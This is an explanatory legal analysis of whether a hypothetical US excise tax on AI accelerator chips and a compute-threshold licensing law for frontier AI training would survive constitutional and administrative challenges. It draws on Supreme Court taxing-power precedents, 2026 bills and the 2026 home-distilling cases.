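# Legal durability of AI chip excise taxes and compute-based licensing in the United States

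## The two instruments and the ways a federal law can fail in court

The United States government could slow or steer the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems with an excise tax on AI chips or a licensing rule for large AI training runs. The tax would make the chips more expensive, while the licensing rule would forbid the largest training runs unless a federal agency approved them. Congress has enacted neither. If it did, companies with billions of dollars at stake would very likely sue. The choice between the two therefore depends in part on their legal durability, meaning whether they would survive a court challenge and stay enforceable afterward, and not only on whether they are good policy.

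### Two specimen laws

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, computers pass text or other data through the model and adjust the parameters again and again until its predictions improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so a count of arithmetic operations is a fair measure of a run's size. For language models, engineers often use the approximation

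operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model that uses one trillion parameters on every token, and trains on 16 trillion tokens, takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10^26. A compute threshold is the number of operations in a training run above which a legal rule applies. At a threshold of 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion), the rule covers the larger of these two nearly identical runs and leaves the smaller one alone.

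Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, carry out thousands of operations at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. Developers of advanced models link tens of thousands of accelerators together.

Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* defines an excise as a tax on a specific good or activity. The usual examples are taxes on cigarettes, gasoline and betting. An excise can raise money, discourage the taxed good or activity, or do both. A license is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. A developer who only has to register or report can go ahead after filing, but one who needs a license must wait for approval.

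This report compares two hypothetical acts of Congress. The first imposes a 25% excise tax on the price of each accelerator chip, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, when a company makes, sells or imports it. The second requires anyone carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations to have a license from a federal agency.

The same project can fall under both the excise and the license. Suppose a $30,000 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 30,000 chips about 96 days. Those chips cost $900 million before tax, and the specimen excise adds $225 million. The tax does not depend on how the buyer uses the chips, so a weather service would face the same added cost as an AI laboratory. The specimen license does not change the price of a chip. It blocks any run above the threshold until the agency acts and does not affect smaller runs. Much of the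 legal difference between the two arises because the excise applies to an object in commerce, while the license applies to an activity that some people regard as a form of expression.

### Four ways to fail

Congress can pass laws only under the powers the Constitution gives it, which Article I lists. The specimen excise would rest on the taxing power, which covers taxes, duties, imposts and excises. The specimen license would rest on the commerce power, which covers interstate and foreign commerce. The Necessary and Proper Clause extends both somewhat by letting Congress pass laws that carry its listed powers into effect. An act that falls outside all of these powers fails in court. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990 because carrying a gun near a school was not economic activity of the kind that Congress may regulate as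 commerce.

A law can also fall well within one of Congress's listed powers and still violate a right. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on indecent material online because they violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, not because they exceeded the commerce power. A licensing rule for AI training is open to a similar objection, that it is a prior restraint, meaning a government bar on speech before the speaker makes it. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. A few flat prohibitions limit taxes in much the same way, although they are not personal rights in the ordinary sense. The most important here is the Export Clause, which bans any federal tax or duty on articles exported from a state. Excises must also be uniform throughout the country, a requirement that a flat 25% rate easily meets.

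Actions by presidents and agencies can also fail in court for lack of legal authority. An agency has only the authority that a statute gives it. A president has some powers directly from the Constitution, chiefly over the military and foreign affairs, but these include no power to tax and no general power to license private industry. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it, though Congress could have passed a law permitting it.

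Executive measures can also fail on procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that makes a binding rule must usually publish a draft, take comments and give coherent reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the department, though it had authority to change the rule, had not given adequate reasons for the repeal. The act does not apply to presidents, but the statutes they rely on often require an investigation or a formal finding first. For instance, the 25% import tariff on advanced AI chips that President Trump ordered in January 2026 followed a Commerce Department investigation, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026).

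Most of these requirements do not apply to Congress. It needs no statute to authorize its laws, and it can legislate without hearings, public comment or an explanation. The Constitution does set a few rules for how bills become law, including that revenue bills must start in the House. Senators commonly meet this rule by writing their text into a bill the House has already passed, and courts have been reluctant to strike down a tax on this ground. An act of Congress is therefore vulnerable mainly if Congress lacked the power to pass it or if it violates a right. An executive measure can fail for those reasons too, or because it lacks statutory authority or followed faulty procedure.

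Three doctrines govern how much Congress can leave to the executive, and how much the executive can find in what Congress wrote.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency or president to have clear authorization from Congress for an action of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have let regulators shift electricity generation away from coal.

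Under Chevron deference, named for a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an intelligible principle when it hands decisions to the executive. The Supreme Court has not struck down an act of Congress for violating the doctrine since the 1930s, but litigants keep raising it and several justices have wanted to make it stricter.

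The major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference both make it harder for an agency to regulate AI under an old or vague statute. Nondelegation threatens the statute itself, and it belongs with challenges to Congress's power because the complaint is that Congress gave away a decision it had to make. Together, these doctrines make a licensing law hard to draft, because narrow wording may not cover next year's models and very broad wording invites the argument that Congress set no standard at all.

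| Way to fail | Specimen excise | Specimen license | A similar measure by a president or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | Is the charge a tax? | Is training commerce, and does the act give the agency a standard? | The same limits apply |
| Violation of a right or flat prohibition | Export Clause, if the tax reaches exported chips | Prior restraint, if training counts as speech | The same limits apply |
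| No statutory authority | Only for the tax agency's later rules | Only for the licensing agency's later rules and decisions | The central question, with the major questions doctrine against the government |
| Faulty procedure | Slight risk for the act itself | Slight risk for the act, real risk for each licensing decision | Comments, reasons, investigations or findings |

The third column makes the legal risk look smaller than it is. The specimen license is an act of Congress, but it has no practical effect until an agency writes application rules and starts to grant or refuse licenses. A developer can challenge each of those steps on all four grounds, because each is an executive measure. The specimen excise also needs some administration, above all a regulation on which chips count as accelerators. But Congress has already fixed the rate, the base and the moment of payment, which leaves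 far fewer decisions to challenge.

The grounds also differ in how easily the government can recover from a loss. An agency that made a procedural error can often redo the procedure correctly, which takes a year or two. If the agency lacked statutory authority, Congress can grant it. If a court rules that Congress lacked the power or that the law violates a right, the government can only redesign the law or seek a constitutional amendment. A statute can therefore be challenged on fewer grounds than an agency rule, but a loss is harder to repair.

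### Where proposals stood in late 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Any new bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The pending bills therefore show little more than what their sponsors want.

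Licensing is better represented among existing proposals than the excise tax. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a model review process in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as in effect a permit system, in which the head of the agency would define "advanced" AI and could change the threshold over time. The specimen license leaves much less to the agency because the statute sets its numerical threshold.

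Other bills would not require a license to train. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has the same threshold as the specimen license, more than 10^26 operations, but it prohibits deploying a system without taking part in federal testing. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner would make developers register frontier models before marketing them and give the National Security Agency access for testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models. In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, on federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment, went to committee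 on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

There were many tax bills too, but they targeted other things. Part of their appeal is that a company owes an excise whether or not it makes a profit. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Leddy's August survey, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, covers Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to tax electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. The survey also describes Casar's tax on tokens, with a rate that depends on unemployment, and Warner's bill to withdraw a depreciation break from data centers. In September,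 Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies, which Bramwell (2026) reported in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*.

Several proposals resemble a chip excise, but none is a true one. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, mention proposals to tax the computing power that builds or runs AI models. Muresianu describes a Sanders report that favored excises on automating technology, a phrase broad enough to include chips. Ramzanali's 34 options include two chip taxes, a "computer equipment tax" and an "AI chip tariff or export fee". The listed payers are data center operators and chip importers and exporters, but not chip manufacturers. The specimen excise would also tax chips as they leave American factories.

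Senator Ron Wyden's tax proposal probably has the best prospects, since OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) reports that he is in line to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee. On October 23, 2026, he released draft text for an excise on data center operators and the repeal of several tax breaks for data centers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's August white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind the tax. The staff proposed taxing operators' gross receipts from data centers in the United States at a low single-digit rate.

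That tax differs from the specimen excise in almost every respect. The operator pays it every year, in proportion to income from the facility. If a $30,000 chip earned its operator $15,000 a year and the rate were 3%, the operator would owe $450 a year on that chip, whereas the specimen excise would be a single charge of $7,500. The staff also proposed to exempt small corporate computer rooms and, for all but the largest companies, the share of a data center's assets that predates 2024. The specimen excise has no such exemptions, so a chip for a hospital's back office would be taxed at the full 25%.

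Chip prices enter Wyden's design indirectly. A company that runs AI services on its own data centers has no separate receipts to tax, so the staff proposed a minimum figure for the biggest operators and customers, calculated from costs that include part of the price of equipment. A chip excise has the same problem with a company such as Google, which designs accelerators for its own use and may never sell them at a market price. Federal excises on manufacturers already have rules for estimating a price in such cases, so this is more a drafting problem than a constitutional one.

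The most important difference in court may be purpose. The Democratic staff presented their tax as a source of revenue for workers and communities and wrote that it would not end data center development. A sponsor who wanted a chip excise to slow AI down could not easily say the same, and a challenger would quote that sponsor's speeches to argue that the charge was really a penalty.

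## NFIB v. Sebelius: when a charge counts as a tax

A company that attacked the chip excise as a disguised penalty would have to overcome the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance from 2014 onward, and those who went without owed a "shared responsibility payment" to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For 2016, Congress set the payment at 2.5% of household income, with a floor of $695 and a ceiling equal to the average price of a basic insurance plan. Twenty-six states, a small-business federation and several individuals sued, arguing that Congress had no power to make people buy insurance.

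The government argued that the requirement regulated commerce and, in the alternative, that the payment was a tax. The Court rejected the commerce argument, which matters for the specimen license, and accepted the tax argument, which matters for the specimen excise.

### Why the mandate failed as a regulation of commerce

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate commerce assumes some commerce to regulate. Congress can regulate even a local activity if, added up across the country, it substantially affects interstate trade. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a federal penalty on a farmer who grew extra wheat for his own farm, because farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it. Roberts distinguished that farmer, who was at least growing wheat, from people without insurance, who were doing nothing. He thought that if Congress could order a purchase whenever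 not buying affected a market, it could order everyone to buy vegetables, since bad diets also raise health costs. The government argued that nearly everyone needs health care eventually, but Roberts answered that Congress cannot regulate people now for commerce they may engage in later.

The four dissenters (Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito) agreed with Roberts on this point in a separate opinion, so it had five votes. Justice Ginsburg and the three remaining justices disagreed. She argued that people who skip insurance are choosing to insure themselves, which is an economic decision like any other.

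This ruling poses little threat to the specimen license, which restricts companies already engaged in an activity and does not order anyone to train a model. Those companies use perhaps $900 million worth of chips bought across state or national borders. Even a training run whose results never leave the laboratory resembles the farmer's wheat, which Congress could regulate. *NFIB* would threaten a more unusual AI law, such as one ordering companies with no AI business to buy computing time for public research.

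### Why the payment survived as a tax

Roberts then joined Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan to uphold the payment under the taxing power. The only consequence of going without insurance was a larger bill from the IRS, so the Court could read the law as taxing people for going without it, much as they are taxed for buying gasoline (opinion reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2012).

The payment counted as a tax because of how it worked, whatever Congress had called it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) lists the features the Court relied on. The payment was small enough that people could reasonably choose it over buying insurance. In 2016 a person earning $35,000 would owe about $60 for each month without insurance, while a policy would cost around $400 a month. The Congressional Budget Office expected about four million people a year to choose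 to pay. People owed the money whether or not they knew they were doing anything wrong. The IRS collected it through the ordinary tax system, and Congress had barred the agency from prosecuting people who did not pay. The payment would also raise about $4 billion a year in revenue.

Roberts added that a penalty is a punishment for an unlawful act. People who paid instead of buying insurance faced no further legal consequence, so the Court did not have to treat them as lawbreakers.

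The taxing power lets Congress only collect money, so under this reading a company that paid the specimen excise could train any model it liked. Two federal appeals courts repeated this limit in April 2026 when they ruled on home distilling, according to The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home-distilling ban*.

The dissenters objected that Congress had called the payment a penalty eighteen times, and that the statute first said people "shall" have insurance and then charged those who disobeyed. They said the Court had never held that a penalty for breaking the law becomes a tax because it is small, and they accused the majority of rewriting the statute. Roberts answered that Congress cannot enlarge or shrink its constitutional powers by choosing a word. But he did treat the word "penalty" as decisive under a separate statute on when taxpayers may sue, because Congress wrote both laws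 and could decide how they fit together.

The dissent threatens a chip excise less than its tone suggests. The four dissenting justices argued that Congress had not written the payment as a tax, but they did not deny that it could have. Congress would call the specimen excise a tax, place it in the tax code and forbid nothing, so the point that divided the Court five to four would not arise. That is reassuring because Ginsburg and Breyer, two of the five justices in the majority, have left the Court.

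### The child labor tax

Calling a charge a tax does not guarantee that courts will uphold it. Congress called its charge on child labor an "excise tax", but the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). Among other rules, the law barred factories from employing children under fourteen and from having those aged fourteen or fifteen work more than eight hours a day. An employer who broke these rules at any time in the year owed 10% of the year's net profits. Drexel Furniture, a North Carolina manufacturer, received a bill for $6,312.79 because one boy under fourteen had worked in its factory in 1919. It paid under protest and sued for a refund.

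Chief Justice William Howard Taft found four things wrong with the tax:

- It fell on departures from a detailed code of conduct.
- Its size had no relation to the offense. The company would have owed the same 10% for one boy on one day as for five hundred children all year.
- An employer who honestly mistook a child's age owed nothing, and a test of guilty knowledge belongs to penalties.
- Labor Department officials could inspect the factories along with the tax collectors.

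The payment in *NFIB* had only some of these features. It also pushed people toward conduct that Congress wanted, but it was far smaller than the cost of complying, applied whether or not a person knowingly failed to comply, and was collected only by the IRS.

Taft also wrote that if the charge had been an excise "on a commodity or other thing of value", the Court's earlier decisions might have stopped it from inferring a prohibition from the heavy burden alone. This remark would help defenders of a chip excise because an accelerator chip is a commodity, whereas the charge Taft was considering applied to conduct, the employment of children.

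Much of the basis for *Bailey* is also gone. In 1918 the Court had ruled in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* that Congress could not use the commerce power to regulate child labor, and Taft treated the tax as an attempt to get around that ruling. He conceded that where a government can both tax and penalize, the difference between the two may not matter. The Court overruled *Hammer* in 1941, so Congress can now forbid child labor and fine employers who use it.

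A challenger would therefore have to show both that the chip excise is a penalty and that Congress could not impose it as a regulation of commerce. The second would be very hard to show for a product that constantly crosses state and national borders. But in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, a 2026 firearms case, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to uphold part of a tax law under the commerce power because Congress had never invoked that power. That reasoning is in tension with *NFIB*, where Roberts repeated an older rule that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress names. Congress could avoid the dispute by including a sentence in the act that invokes both the taxing and commerce powers.

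### Taxes meant to discourage

The Court has upheld many taxes that Congress plainly meant as deterrents, some of them very steep. The main cases, with the failures alongside, are these:

| Case | What Congress taxed | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869) | Notes issued by state banks | 10%, up from 1% | Valid |
| *McCray v. United States* (1904) | Margarine colored to look like butter | 10 cents a pound, against a quarter of a cent for white margarine | Valid |
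| *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922) | Use of child labor | 10% of the year's net profits | Invalid |
| *United States v. Constantine* (1935) | Liquor sales that broke state law | $1,000, on top of the ordinary $25 | Invalid |
| *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937) | Dealing in machine guns, sawed-off shotguns and similar weapons | $200 a year for each dealer | Valid |
| *United States v. Sanchez* (1950) | Marijuana transfers to unregistered buyers | $100 an ounce, against $1 for registered buyers | Valid |
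| *United States v. Kahriger* (1953) | Taking bets | $50 a year, alongside a 10% tax on wagers | Valid |

The bank-note tax drove state notes out of circulation, as Congress intended, and a national currency replaced them. In response to the complaint that the tax was too high, the Court said that voters, not judges, are the check on oppressive taxes. The Court also relied on Congress's power over money, so *Veazie Bank* is weaker support for the taxing power alone than it first appears.

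*McCray* has no such second ground. The dairy industry was widely known to want yellow margarine off the market. McCray, a retailer, had bought a fifty-pound package of yellow margarine with stamps for a quarter of a cent a pound, according to the extract published by Oregon State University. The stamps came to 12.5 cents, but the tax due was $5. The Court held that judges may not strike down an excise because they find it oppressive, or even because it destroys the trade.

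Sonzinsky, a gun dealer, argued that the $200 charge was a penalty meant to suppress the trade in certain weapons. In 1937, the Supreme Court declined to look for hidden motives behind a law that was, on its face, a tax. It observed that every tax discourages the thing taxed to some extent. The same act put a separate $200 tax on each sale or other transfer, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas equates to about $5,000 today.

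Motive is therefore of limited use to someone challenging a tax. The National Constitution Center, a museum and legal education group, reads *NFIB* as rejecting any test based on a charge's main purpose. The Court has repeatedly refused to decide tax cases based on what a law's sponsors said about it. *Constantine* is the exception because the majority asked whether the charge's purpose was to punish, but it found the answer in the statute rather than in speeches.

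The revenue requirement is also easy to meet. *Kahriger* compares annual receipts from several valid taxes: about $4.4 million from the new wagering tax, $28,911 from the firearms taxes and $3,501 from taxes on adulterated butter and filled cheese. In 1968 the Court overruled *Kahriger* on self-incrimination, but not on the taxing power. A charge that raises nothing may not qualify, however. Congress reduced the health insurance payment to zero starting in 2019, and a federal appeals court then held that it could no longer count as a tax. The Supreme Court reversed in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing, and left that question open.

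### The chip excise at 25% and at 400%

At 25%, the specimen excise passes every part of the test. The buyer may do anything with the chip, and liability doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or intent. The IRS collects the tax, which would raise $7.5 billion on a million chips. The tax makes up a fifth of the final price. In *NFIB*, the Court noted without criticism that federal and state taxes can exceed half the retail price of cigarettes, which means a combined rate above 100% of the pre-tax price.

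At 400%, the tax on a $30,000 chip is $120,000 and the buyer pays $150,000. A cluster of 30,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion instead of $900 million. A tax that large would give challengers an argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, named the payment's relatively small size as one of the majority's reasons in *NFIB*, and Roberts repeated Taft's warning that a so-called tax can become so punitive that it stops being one. But he added that the Court did not need to decide where that point lies. *McCray* and Taft's own remark about commodities still favor the government. The tax would also have little trouble raising enough revenue, because three or four taxed chips would roughly match the 1952 firearms receipts even after inflation. The 400% excise would probably survive, though less certainly than the 25% version.

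No case sets a maximum rate, partly because the same percentage can have very different effects on different goods. A 10% tax was enough to drive state bank notes out of circulation, while millions of people still buy cigarettes taxed at more than 100%. Suppose an accelerator lasts five years and earns its operator $15,000 a year before power and other costs. The $75,000 total covers a taxed price of $37,500 but only half of the $150,000 price under a 400% tax. If the accelerator earns $60,000 a year, it brings in $300,000 and is worth buying even at the higher price. A judge who set a constitutional ceiling would have to forecast AI companies' earnings, and the ceiling would change as those earnings changed.

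In 2012, the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel proposed that courts treat a charge as a tax if it reduces an activity while raising money from it, and as a penalty if it all but stops the activity. The Court has not adopted this as a general rule, and *McCray* is hard to reconcile with it.

The Court has also always had grounds other than the rate for its decisions. It upheld a tax on yellow margarine that was forty times the tax on white margarine. It struck down an extra charge on lawbreaking liquor dealers, also forty times the ordinary tax, because the dealers owed it for committing a crime.

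*Department of Revenue of Montana v. Kurth Ranch* (1994), a case about double punishment rather than Congress's taxing power, supports the same conclusion. Montana taxed illegal marijuana at more than eight times its market value. The Court held that the tax was a punishment, but it wrote that a high rate and a deterrent purpose were not enough by themselves to make it one. The deciding factors were that the tax applied only to people who had committed a crime, and to drugs that the police had already seized.

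### A charge for crossing the compute threshold

Suppose Congress keeps the rate at 25% but collects only from companies that carry out a training run above 10^26 operations, and charges them on all their accelerators. A company with 30,000 chips that stops at 9.6 × 10^25 operations owes nothing. If it continues to 1.02 × 10^26, it owes $225 million, and it owes no more if it carries out five such runs.

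Here the excise starts to look like a penalty, even at a rate that was safe before, because liability now depends on what the company does and the amount bears little relation to how much of it the company does. Those were two of Taft's four complaints. Congress could easily introduce the other two by accident. A sponsor might excuse companies that crossed the threshold by mistake, which would add a test of knowledge, or let an AI safety agency inspect the data centers. If the charge fell only on unlicensed runs, it would be a fine for an unlawful act, and the taxing power alone could not support it.

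The plain threshold charge could survive in court. The Supreme Court upheld a tax on conduct in *Kahriger* and a tax on a failure to act in *NFIB*, and Congress could address the objection about proportion by charging for each operation above the threshold. At $2 for every 10^18 operations above the threshold, the run of 1.02 × 10^26 would cost $4 million and a run of 2 × 10^26 would cost $200 million. That looks much more like a tax on wagers than like the child labor tax. If a court still called it a penalty, the commerce power would very likely support it.

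By then, however, the tax would depend on the same power as the license and would face some of the same objections. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a state tax on newspapers' paper and ink, in part because an exemption left only a handful of large papers paying it. If training counts as expression, that precedent would apply far more directly to a charge on five or six AI laboratories than to a tax on every accelerator, including those used by the weather service.

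### Uniform rates and a House bill

The Court reads the uniformity requirement geographically, so Congress can set different rates for different products or buyers as long as the same rule applies in every state. It could exempt universities, for example. An exemption that names a place is harder to defend. The 1980 windfall profit tax on crude oil exempted certain Alaskan oil, mostly from above the Arctic Circle, and producers elsewhere objected. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the Court upheld the exemption because Congress had relied on neutral facts about the climate, remoteness and cost of drilling there. An exemption for chips from a plant in one favored state would be hard to justify on similar grounds.

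Congress can just as easily comply with the rule that revenue bills start in the House, but it has to remember to do so. In 1915 a federal trial court struck down a tax on cotton futures contracts because the bill had begun in the Senate. Congress then passed the tax again, starting in the House. It is safer for the Senate to replace the text of a House bill than to start its own. In 1982 the Senate removed everything but the enacting clause from a House tax bill that would have lost almost $1 billion over five years, and put in measures expected to raise about $100 billion over three. Several taxpayers sued, and the appeals courts that heard their cases upheld the law. The rule does not apply to a charge that funds a particular program. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Court allowed a charge on convicted offenders that began in the Senate, because nearly all the money went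 to a fund for crime victims. A chip excise reserved for an AI safety institute could probably start in the Senate for the same reason.

### Why not tax ownership every year?

A yearly tax on owning accelerators would appeal to anyone who wants to slow AI because it would reach every chip in use, not only new ones. But it would also be subject to the constitutional rule that Congress must apportion direct taxes among the states by population. Head taxes are direct taxes, and since 1895 the Court has treated taxes on personal property (movable things such as machines) the same way. The Sixteenth Amendment lifted the requirement only for income taxes.

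Apportioning a chip tax by population would be absurd. Suppose Congress wants to raise $10 billion a year. Two states that each have 2% of the population would each owe $200 million. If one has a million accelerators and the other has a thousand, owners would pay $200 per chip in the first state and $200,000 per chip in the second. Congress last passed a general direct tax in 1861, on land and buildings, and the difficulty of dividing such a tax fairly is a large part of why it has not tried again.

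*Moore v. United States* (2024) made the ownership tax look even riskier. Charles and Kathleen Moore held shares in an Indian company that had earned profits but paid them no dividends, and Congress taxed them on their share of those profits. They argued that they had received no income, so the charge was an unapportioned tax on property. The Court ruled against them, seven to two, because the company had received the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. The Court also restated that direct taxes generally fall on persons or property, while indirect taxes fall on activities and transactions. Four justices, two of them in dissent, said that income must be realized (actually received in some form) before Congress can tax it without apportionment. Justice Barrett stressed that taxes on property remain subject to apportionment.

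When Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal wealth tax in 2019, opponents almost immediately called it unconstitutional (Glogower 2024, *Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*). An annual chip tax would meet the same objection because it would be a small wealth tax on one kind of asset.

The specimen excise avoids the problem because it taxes the event of making, selling or importing a chip. Courts have always classed taxes on making and selling goods as excises. According to annotations published by Justia, a legal publisher, the Court upheld the gift tax as an excise because it applied to a single power of ownership, the power to give property away, and not to ownership as a whole. A tax on selling likewise applies to a single power of ownership. If a company makes chips for its own data centers, Congress can tax each chip when the company makes it or first uses it.

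Senator Wyden's tax on data center operators also looks safe on this point. In 1904 the Court upheld a tax on sugar refiners' gross receipts as an excise on carrying on a business. His committee's Democratic staff also proposed a minimum charge calculated partly from equipment prices. That charge comes closer to a property tax, although an operator would still owe it only for running a data center.

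Supporters could defend an annual chip tax as an excise on use rather than a tax on ownership. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Court upheld a yearly tax of $1 to $10 per carriage without apportionment, and it later explained the carriage tax as an excise on use. In 1914 it treated an annual charge on foreign-built yachts similarly. Congress could therefore tax the use of accelerators each year and exempt idle ones, which might well work. But companies rarely buy $30,000 accelerators to leave them idle, so a challenger would argue that the tax on use is effectively a tax on ownership.

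The safer excise could cover unsold chips in a warehouse, since in *Patton v. Brady* (1902) the Court let Congress impose an additional tax on tobacco that had already been taxed and was waiting for sale. It would not cover chips already running in data centers, because those are not for sale. Congress would have to either tax their use and accept the greater risk in court, or wait to tax their replacements.

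## The home-distilling and firearms cases: how much regulation a tax can carry

A tax of $7,500 a chip gives buyers a reason to hide chips. A Congress that passed the specimen excise would probably want to know who made each accelerator, who bought it and where it went, and might want to forbid arrangements that make evasion easy. The taxing power alone covers only the collection of money, so any further rule has to rest on the Necessary and Proper Clause or another of Congress's powers. In 2026 federal courts decided three cases that test how much regulation a tax can support. Two concerned homemade whiskey and reached opposite results, and the third concerned gun silencers.

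### The ban on home stills

Federal law taxes most spirits at $13.50 per proof gallon, a gallon that is half alcohol. The tax applies as soon as the spirit exists. Distillers must register, get a permit, give inspectors keys and let them in at any hour. The law also forbids stills in places including boats, breweries, homes, and the sheds and yards attached to homes. Violators face up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress first banned home stills in 1866 and kept the ban when it overhauled the liquor tax in 1868. Much of the 1868 overhaul is still in force.

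Scott McNutt, who legally distills fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house, wanted to distill alcohol to drink. He, three other hobbyists and their association sued. On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them in *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Edith Jones's opinion appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government's request for Supreme Court review.

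Jones began with the taxing power. The ban does not give home distillers the choice that *NFIB* requires, which is to distill and pay the tax. She also thought the ban reduced revenue, because it prevents taxable whiskey from being made.

She then turned to the Necessary and Proper Clause. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court required a law under this clause to be "plainly adapted" to carrying out one of Congress's listed powers. Jones thought the ban failed that test because the government could license home distillers and hold them to the same rules and penalties as everyone else. She relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), which concerned a federal ban on selling lamp oil mixed with naphtha. The government had argued that the ban helped sales of other oils, which Congress taxed, but the Supreme Court found that connection too remote.

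A law under the clause must also be "proper", and Jones objected that the government's argument had no limit. If Congress could ban an activity at home because people might hide taxable conduct there, it could also ban remote work. She accepted the other liquor regulations. In her view, the rules on making, bottling and labeling spirits help officials collect the tax, while the ban on home stills prevents the taxed activity.

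Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in *Ream v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. John Ream, who owns an Ohio brewery, wanted to make whiskey at home for himself and his wife. Judge Raymond Kethledge agreed with Jones that the taxing power alone could not support the ban, but disagreed about the Necessary and Proper Clause.

Kethledge relied on *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), which upheld a rule that packages of taxed tobacco contain nothing but tobacco. In that case, the Supreme Court said Congress may adopt any rule for making and handling taxed goods, as long as the rule is not unreasonable. Kethledge found the ban on home distilling reasonable because people can easily hide a still at home and inspectors have more trouble searching homes than distilleries.

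Kethledge also answered the objection about revenue. If hobbyists would make 1,000 proof gallons at home and pay tax on only 200, the government would collect $2,700 without the ban. With the ban, it would collect $13,500 if they bought 1,000 proof gallons from distilleries instead, but only $1,350 if they bought 100. Whether the ban raises revenue therefore depends on how people respond, and Kethledge left that judgment to Congress. Jones considered only the whiskey that the ban stops people from making.

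Kethledge's ruling is narrower than his test suggests. He stressed that Americans had evaded liquor taxes since the founding and that a House committee estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of spirits escaped the tax. He wrote that alcohol was close to unique in this respect, so his reasoning would not let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking. His account slightly simplifies the history, because Congress had already banned home stills once by the time the committee reported.

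Judge Mathis, dissenting in *Ream*, would have dismissed the case because Ream faced no credible threat of prosecution. Ream had not applied for a permit or received a warning letter, and the latest conviction he could cite was more than fifty years old. No judge in either appeals court dissented on the merits.

### What the Supreme Court will decide

The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026 to consider in *McNutt* whether the ban on distilling in particular places, including homes, is necessary and proper for carrying out Congress's power to lay and collect taxes. The challengers' brief is due on January 13, 2027, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). At the end of November the Court had not set a date for argument. If it hears the case this term, a decision will probably come by early summer.

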